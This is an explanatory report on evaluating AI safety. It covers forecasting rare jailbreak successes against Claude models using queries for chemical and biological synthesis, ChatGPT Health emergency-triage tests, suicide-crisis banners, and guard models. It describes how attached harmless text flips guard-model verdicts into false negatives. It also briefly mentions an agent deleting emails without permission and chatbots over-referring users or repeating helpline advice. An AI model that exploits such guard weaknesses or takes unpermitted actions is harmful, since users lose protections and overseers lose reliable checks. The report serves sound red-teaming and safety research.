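### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A small set of test prompts can miss a rare failure, even if the prompts are realistic. Jones and colleagues designed their forecasting method for such failures. To test it, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions for making the substance.

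The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a harmful answer. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000, that chance is one in 10,000. Most of the experiments used one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities. This is fast, but it ignores other wordings that would be just as harmful.

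They found a regular pattern among the riskiest queries. If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The highest score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries adds about the same amount to it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest one indicates what to expect once in every 1,000 queries, and the tenth riskiest indicates what to expect once in every 100. The method fits a line through the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers. An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow:

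| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to cause a failure one time in ten.

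Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 users each send a query with a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

To check the method, the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each before safety training. Across all combinations, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some were much further off, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

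The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They generated at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

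The forecasts can help red-teamers decide how to spend their budget. In one experiment, red-teamers could generate queries with an expensive model or many more with a cheap one. The forecasts correctly identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

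The largest simulated deployment in these experiments had 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular chatbot receives, because checking a forecast for billions would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with real queries while a model is in use, so that the method depends less on how well the test queries match real ones. Developers could then estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. The updated forecasts would reflect a new topic, such as a crisis in the Middle East, only after people had started asking about it.

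## A stress test of ChatGPT Health on emergencies, and its replication

NNSA's results are secret, so outsiders cannot check how well its experts tested Claude. In January 2026 a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched on January 7. The team then published every prompt and answer, which allowed other researchers to rerun the cases. Users can link their medical records to ChatGPT Health and ask how soon they should see a doctor.

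Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the reference label, and over-triage means advising more urgent care. Under-triage is usually the more dangerous error because it can delay life-saving treatment.

### Sixteen versions of each case

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 cases. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests, heart rate and a physical examination.

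The team then varied four details of each case. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some patients had trouble getting care, for example because they lacked insurance or transport. Some mentioned another person's mistaken opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Every combination of these details gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each case, or 960 prompts.

A test that combines details in this way is called factorial. Its main advantage is that every answer counts towards several comparisons. Half of the 960 prompts came from women, so all the answers help to measure the effect of sex, as well as the effects of race, obstacles to care and other people's opinions. Both sides of each comparison contain the same illnesses, so the advice cannot differ because one group is sicker. It can still differ by chance, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently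 each time and the team collected only one answer to each version.

Three physicians set the reference labels by independently choosing from four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. They relied on published guidelines and their own expertise, and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They settled on a single level for 30 of the 60 cases and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other 30, which included a suspected blood clot in the leg. Ramaswamy and colleagues call these 30 "edge" cases, but such cases need not be rare or unfamiliar, so "borderline" is a clearer name.

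Each prompt asked for a short explanation, a letter for one of the four levels, and a confidence percentage. It told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

### Results at each level of urgency

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. The table covers the 30 cases with a single correct level.

| Reference label | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
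|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

These errors would be hard to fix by making ChatGPT Health more cautious in general. A more cautious version would send more emergencies to hospital, but also more people with minor problems to a doctor.

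The over-triage looks less serious. ChatGPT Health never sent a minor case to the emergency department. Of the 83 over-triaged responses to minor cases, 31 concerned one scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. The reference label for this scenario is to stay at home, but suggesting a doctor's appointment is a mild error at most.

Test results helped ChatGPT Health recognise minor illness. In one case, a 24-year-old man described a sore throat and a slight fever. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 13 of the 16 versions that gave only these symptoms, and none of the versions that also gave a negative strep test and a normal white-cell count. Test results did not help with emergencies, where it under-triaged 56% of cases with results and 47% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

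Its explanations often identified the danger. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient could breathe out at only 62% of the usual peak speed, and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood. ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health sometimes named the condition correctly but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

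Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these patients to the emergency department. The researchers concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is developing. They ran this test on January 27, more than two weeks after the main one, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

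The confidence percentages would have been little use as a warning of errors. In the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the researchers report average confidence of 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. That gap mostly reflected differences in difficulty between cases. Among versions of the same case, confidence did not predict which answers were right. A guardrail that escalated the least confident answers would therefore probably have missed many of the errors.

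### Friends and relatives who play down symptoms

Of the four details, only other people's opinions had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases. The advice differed from that given for the basic version of the same case in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when the patient mentioned an opinion, and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when the patient did not. This is an example of anchoring, in which an early suggestion pulls a later judgement towards it.

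The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) makes the effect seem larger than the ratio calculated directly from the totals, which is (32/208) / (8/232), or about 4.5. The published figure allows for some cases being much easier to shift than others.

The paper's summary attributes the effect to family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but some of the opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13% of patients who mentioned an opinion and 18% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The test therefore shows that a friend's remark can change a close decision, but it does not show that such remarks make ChatGPT Health miss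 clear emergencies.

The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it could have missed one. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in the same group of cases. The data are compatible with a true difference from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

### Two illnesses behind the headline figure

The result that attracted most attention was the 51.6% under-triage of emergencies, which gave Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) its title. The supplementary tables from Ramaswamy and colleagues show where the 33 misses occurred:

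| Emergency case | Misses in 16 versions |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |

The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33. The 64 responses are not independent, because the 16 versions of a case describe the same patient with the same illness. A chatbot that misjudges one version is likely to misjudge the others.

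Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts divides the number of responses by a factor that grows with the correlation within each family. The table gives a rough estimate of 0.62 for this correlation, which would be 1 if ChatGPT Health got every case either entirely right or entirely wrong. The divisor is then 1 + 15 × 0.62 = 10.3, so the 64 responses provide about as much information as six independent ones.

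With 33 misses in 64 independent tests, the true miss rate would probably lie between 39% and 64%. With three misses in six, it could be from 12% to 88%. Even that range is valid only if the cases are a random sample of emergencies, but these cases cover two hand-picked illnesses.

One of the journal's referees similarly objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most of the variations do not affect its output. The 960 responses are still useful for measuring whether details such as race change the advice, which a factorial design does well, but estimating how often a chatbot misses emergencies requires many different emergencies.

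The perfect score on textbook emergencies calls for the same caution, because its 128 responses covered only four illnesses. Four successes in four independent tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Combining all six illnesses would reduce the headline figure to 17% (33 misses in 192 responses). Neither the headline figure nor the 17% is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in use, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

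### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the result depended on the exam-like prompt. They gave the 60 published cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, either in the original wording or rewritten to sound more like a patient, and asked for either a letter or an answer in the model's own words. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models then converted the prose answers into letters.

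| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | own words | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Accuracy across all the cases varied by less than six percentage points, while under-triage of the four emergencies tripled.

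The symptoms-only case of diabetic ketoacidosis shows why. When the tested models answered the patient-style message in prose, they typically recognised the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketone levels immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judging models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the tested models had to reply to the same message with one letter, all 12 responses chose the emergency department.

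About 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Such advice may be safe if the patient has a glucose meter and follows the instructions, and dangerous otherwise. The experiment also cannot show whether the format changed the models' advice or only its score, because the researchers collected new answers for each format instead of scoring the same answers in different ways.

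Forcing a letter sometimes makes the result worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models an asthma case of their own 25 times in each format. Three of the models recommended emergency care 0, 4 and 6 times when they had to choose a letter, but every time when they answered in prose. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The first version of the paper concluded that answer format, rather than the models' ability, was driving the failures. In the latest version, from October 2026, the researchers withdraw the general claim that natural wording rescues performance.

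### A disputed label for asthma

The symptoms-only asthma case had a low score in every format. With the original prompt, 4 of 12 responses from the six models sent the patient to the emergency department. With patient-style prose, none did. ChatGPT Health had done so in 1 of 16 responses. Either all these models make the same mistake on this case or the reference label is too strict.

A physician who audited some of the answers disagreed that this asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, but Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the patient there. The physician reviewed 15 disputed answers from across the test and chose a level outside the reference range for nine of them.

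The audit is too small to overturn the label, since it relied on one physician and a sample chosen to include difficult answers. But the kappa of 0.90 supports the label less than it appears to, because the three physicians who set the labels all co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. Their agreement shows that they read the same evidence in the same way, but other specialists might read it differently. If the asthma scenario counted as borderline, the headline figure would fall to 5 misses in 32 (16%), with all 5 from a single illness.

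The asthma case with test results is stronger evidence against ChatGPT Health. The six models in the replication chose the emergency department in all 12 responses to the original prompt. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 13 of 16 versions of the case, including the one that the other models received.

### What the replication did not test

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work. According to the Mount Sinai team's records, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. The replication used other models, including GPT-5.4, so good results from those models do not show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely.

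The main replication also used only one of the 16 versions of each case, in which the patient was a white man with no obstacle to care and no opinion from a friend. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies (25%) in that version, so it is fairer to compare the replication's 17% with 25% than with 51.6%.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave two models all 16 versions of the symptoms-only emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis in all eight versions without another person's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included one. This is a much more dangerous form of anchoring than the Mount Sinai team found. The result comes from one case and one model, but the main replication could not have detected it.

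Neither team tested a conversation in which the patient answers the chatbot's questions, which was OpenAI's main objection. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations of several turns, rather than a single recommendation from a single prompt. The spokesperson added that access was limited and that OpenAI was still improving the product's safety before a wider release.

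The objection is reasonable for the symptoms-only cases, where a question about blood sugar or breathing could change the advice. It is less convincing for the asthma case with test results, because the message already contained the warning signs and ChatGPT Health had identified at least one of them.

Some of the Mount Sinai findings therefore still hold, but not the estimate that ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies. It repeatedly told an asthma patient with worrying test results to wait, and it sometimes identified diabetic ketoacidosis without treating it as an emergency. In both studies, advice was also less accurate when test results were missing. The replication did not examine the Mount Sinai finding that a suicide-crisis banner appeared inconsistently.

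### Turning the misses into guardrails

The two illnesses need different guardrails. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a program could check whether the explanation says the patient probably has the condition and, if so, replace any less urgent advice with "go to the emergency department". In at least four of the five misses, the explanation named the condition. A word search would not be enough, because the program would have to recognise negations.

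A similar rule for asthma would raise many false alarms, because many flare-ups do not need emergency care. Physicians would first have to agree on a threshold, such as a certain drop in how fast the patient can exhale or a number of inhaler doses without full relief. The dispute over the reference label suggests agreeing on one would take some work.

Changing the model's instructions is easier than building a separate check, but the effect varies by model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant was correct in 90.0% of the 60 cases, compared with 86.7% when it only chose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The researchers ran each model only once with the new instruction, so small differences may be due to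 chance. Developers should still test such an instruction on each model separately.

### When members of the public ask the questions

OpenAI's objection assumes that a conversation will bring out the missing facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in practice with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

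The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined having the symptoms, looked for help, then chose a course of action and named possible conditions. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times their odds of success.

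The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, often because they had not received all the facts. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so participants had to work out which one was right.

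Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean said in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Doctors, by contrast, learn to ask about symptoms a patient would not think to mention.

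Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The one who described the worst headache ever was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems, according to Michigan Public. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even then, people may still describe their symptoms incompletely or fail to recognise the right suggestion.

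Developers cannot easily replace such a study with a cheaper one. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones. Scores on medical exam questions also predicted the real results poorly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an intermediate test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions before giving advice. This would show whether the chatbot asks for the right facts, but not whether a real patient would supply them.

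### Newer models and a wider range of emergencies

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) covered many more emergencies in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of models available in July 2026. They put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Fifty of the questions described situations that needed immediate emergency care. The models gave free-text answers, and two respiratory physicians graded them without knowing which model had written each one.

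| Model | Emergencies under-triaged | Acceptable level of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 62% |

The two columns do not add up to 100%. No advice is more urgent than immediate emergency care, so the remaining answers must either have lacked a clear recommendation or been severe misses that the researchers counted separately. The under-triage figures alone may therefore make the models look safer than they were.

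Fifty different questions give much better estimates of the miss rate than 16 versions of four cases, but the estimates are still rough, since four misses in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The scale had a separate level for same-day care, so advice to "get seen today" was not recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". The test still allowed no follow-up questions and covered only one area of medicine.

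Performance may differ in other settings. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were 89% accurate overall. They generally recognised emergencies, and confused routine appointments with care at home more often than they missed an emergency. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

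About ten days later, Xiao and colleagues also asked every question again. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that differed in a clinically important way on 9 of the 150 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 16 and Grok 4.1 on 23. The researchers could not tell whether this was ordinary variation or whether the companies had changed the models between rounds.

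## Suicide-crisis safeguards in chatbots

The Mount Sinai team also tested the "Help is available" banner that ChatGPT can show to people with suicidal thoughts. The banner links to 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and in the test it appeared for some suicidal patients but not for others. Developers also train chatbots to recognise distress and respond safely, and OpenAI can alert a relative or friend. Clinicians help design these safeguards, but they disagree about what makes a good response to a suicidal person.

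### What clinicians contribute

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports that older chatbots handled very high and very low suicide risk better than the levels in between. In the largest study, three chatbots from 2024 refused the most dangerous questions but did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk. In another, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, however urgent the case. Companies have since replaced these models.

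To do better, a developer needs to define the risks in between and describe the right response to each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked on both for an update to GPT-5. More than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's network contributed. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health. Others analysed the model's responses, rated their safety or advised on the general approach.

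OpenAI puts the rules into detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, and asks outside experts to review them. Each guide describes one type of sensitive conversation and what the model should and should not do in it. For example, it might specify whether "I wish I wouldn't wake up" counts as a sign of suicidal thinking, whether the chatbot should ask about it directly, and whether it should give a crisis line. OpenAI uses the guides to train the model and evaluate its behavior.

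OpenAI estimated that the update reduced responses that broke its guidelines by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. For self-harm and suicide, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The last two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 65% |
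| Clinicians' ratings of 630 responses in difficult cases | GPT-4o | 52% |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Automated check for prohibited content, self-harm intent | GPT-5, August 2025 | 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) |
| Automated check for prohibited content, self-harm instructions | GPT-5, August 2025 | 44% (from 19.5% to 11.0%) |

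The automated graders apply OpenAI's own policies, so if a policy is wrong, the model can learn the mistake and still score well. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, but they compare the update with an older model.

Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, so OpenAI also built a set of long conversations in which it expected failures. It estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in these conversations.

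Two clinicians judging whether the same response was desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if half the responses were undesirable but only 0.19 if a fifth were. OpenAI did not report the share of undesirable responses. The updated model followed OpenAI's guide in 91% of the difficult conversations, more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

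### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also reported that a court had grouped several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California.

In May, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to deal with warning signs spread over separate conversations. For example, on Monday someone might mention wanting to die, and on Thursday they might ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines. A specially trained model writes a short factual note about the first conversation, which ChatGPT can take into account in the second. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much context from earlier conversations matters, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

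OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the May updates improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The post does not give the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT too cautious or not cautious enough in a later conversation.

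The same month, OpenAI began letting adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver as a Trusted Contact who can be alerted in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if an automated system detects signs of serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the conversation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message with no details of the chat. Human review should prevent many false alarms, but staff see only the conversations the automated system flags.

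The feature also protects only people who have set it up. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Another specialist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others, which may stop them from naming anyone.

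Parents of teenagers can receive similar alerts. In *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, Chakarian (2026) covered a report in October that these alerts had not worked as intended.

Recent models still miss some emergencies. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 90 questions about depression in older people, and two psychiatrists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 30 questions that described emergencies, including suicide risk, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant) advised care that was not urgent enough for five, Gemini for eight and Doubao for 11. One weakness was recognising indirect signs of danger. For example, older people may express suicidal thoughts by putting their affairs in order or refusing treatment, without mentioning suicide.

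### The banner that disappeared

One patient in Ramaswamy and colleagues' triage study was a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought about taking a lot of pills and was seeking help. Like the other patients, this one appeared in two cases, one with only symptoms and one with test results, each in 16 versions. This patient's test results were normal.

The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only case and in none of the 16 responses to the case with normal blood test results, although normal results do not make someone with suicidal thoughts any safer. In all 32 responses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, a level of urgency the physicians had accepted.

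The researchers then added five more patients with suicidal thoughts, bringing the total to seven. Each patient had two cases, one with test results and one without. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 cases, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. Those four cases cover at most four patients, so at least three patients never received a banner in either case. The test results therefore cannot explain every missing banner.

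Ramaswamy and colleagues were especially concerned that the banner seemed less reliable when the patient had a method in mind, which usually suggests greater danger:

| Patient's situation | Cases | Cases with a banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind | 6 | 1 |
| Other suicidal thoughts | 8 | 3 |

This part of the finding is weak. If the banner had appeared in four of the 14 cases at random, the first row would contain one or none about 41% of the time. The only banner in that row also appears to be for the 27-year-old without test results. The contrast between 16 out of 16 and 0 out of 16 is much too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one patient.

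OpenAI has not published the rule that triggers the banner, so nobody outside the company knows why the banner disappeared. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources when it refuses a request for self-harm instructions, but this statement does not cover a patient who asks for help.

The test results may have diluted the warning signs. Suppose a classifier scores each sentence for danger, averages the scores and shows the banner if the average is above 0.5. Two sentences about suicidal thoughts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, average 0.8. Adding three sentences about normal blood tests, each with a score of 0.1, lowers the average to 0.38, so the banner no longer appears. A classifier that used the highest score would still show the banner. Real classifiers are more complicated, but irrelevant text can affect them too.

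The trigger may instead depend on ChatGPT Health's reply. One reply mentioned "suicidal thoughts with a specific method" when test results were left out, while one given with the results included described them as normal and not suggestive of a medical cause. Researchers could investigate by replacing the test results with other harmless text of the same length, such as a recipe. If the banner still disappeared, the medical content would probably not be the cause.

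Some companies publish how their banners work. Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, has a classifier separate from the model that writes the replies. Only the classifier controls the banner, so the banner can appear beside an ordinary reply, for instance when a user mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago. When the classifier confirms a risk, Ash also monitors its own replies more closely for up to five turns, according to *Beyond Simulations* (2026). An outside tester can use this information to tell whether the classifier or the chat model caused a missing banner.

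### How harmless text changes a guard model's verdict

Many developers pair their chatbot with a guard model, a language model that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless extra text changes the verdicts of five such models. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta built for this purpose, and two were general models from OpenAI that the researchers instructed to do the same job.

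Researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and had each guard model judge every request twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages attached. The second version resembled the text a chatbot would produce if it retrieved documents before answering. The passages did not make the requests less harmful, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Since every request was harmful, each of those was a new false negative. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24% of its verdicts changing and about 90% of those changes for the worse. For every 100 requests, it produced roughly 22 new false negatives and corrected two or three.

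The researchers also had the guard models judge chatbots' replies to these requests, with and without the passages. The verdict changed for 8.4% of replies on average. The replies hadn't been labeled with correct verdicts, so the researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% had replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

A single added passage caused most of the changes in verdicts, and adding more passages changed only a few more, so the length of the text was probably not the main cause. Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts, though for most models they changed fewer verdicts on replies than relevant ones did. Asking the models to reason for longer, or warning them about the added text, helped only slightly. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of its family when judging requests but the most stable when judging replies, so developers need to test a guard model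 on each task they plan to use it for.

This shows that a developer can't assume a safeguard tested on short, plain messages will still work when a user pastes in a medical record. It does not explain ChatGPT Health's banner, which may not use a guard model at all. A simple way to test a safeguard is to attach harmless documents to the clinicians' test cases and see whether any verdicts change.

### One guard model or several specialists

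Guard models usually have to detect many kinds of harm besides suicide risk, and the rules for one kind can conflict with the rules for another. For example, if an AI agent deletes a user's emails without permission, the text of its actions contains nothing violent or hateful. Training on offensive language therefore pushes a guard model towards "safe", while training on rules for agents pushes it towards "unsafe". Because the same weights serve both tasks, improving the model on one can make it worse at the other. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this task interference.

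Their alternative, RouteGuard, uses several small guard models. A router, itself a language model, selects which of five specialists should check the conversation. Mo and colleagues call these specialists "experts", but they are models, not people. Each specialist checks only for the kinds of harm assigned to it, and RouteGuard combines their findings. If the router classifies the conversation as harmless, no specialist checks it.

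The table compares specialist models with a single model of the same size trained on every type of harm. The scores are macro F1, averaged here over the types of harm in each group.

| Kind of harm | One model for everything | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions by AI agents | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Physical harm | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Social risks | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 0.83 | 0.82 |

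Specialising helped most with AI agents, whose rules differ most from ordinary content rules, but much of the advantage disappeared in the complete system. With its largest router, RouteGuard scored 0.71 across all 15 types of harm, against 0.705 for the best single model, and the two were almost equally good at telling safe conversations from unsafe ones.

The gap was wider on conversations from two sources excluded from training. RouteGuard told safe conversations from unsafe ones with 87% accuracy, compared with 85% for the best single model. But its score for identifying the type of harm fell to about 0.30, so specialists did not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

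Developers can add a specialist without retraining the others. A company could build one for suicide risk, have clinicians test it, and leave it unchanged while the company works on other harms. The company would still have to update the router and check that suicidal messages reached the specialist. If attached test results led the router to treat a suicidal message as harmless, the message would not reach even a perfect specialist.

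Clinicians would also need to check the labels. In Mo and colleagues' test set of 32,460 conversations, 62% have labels based only on agreement among three language models. People labeled the rest using written definitions.

### The cost of too many warnings

If developers showed crisis banners more readily, fewer suicidal users would go without one. But because real cases are rare, most banners would then appear for people who are not suicidal, just as most of a nuclear-weapons classifier's flags could be false. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 22 false flags for each correct one. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

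An unnecessary warning banner does much less harm than a missed crisis, and most people can ignore it. The harm is greater when the warning replaces the conversation. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, describes one who was frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The person went to sleep instead of calling. The paper describes this as less desirable than a positive step towards help, but also as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

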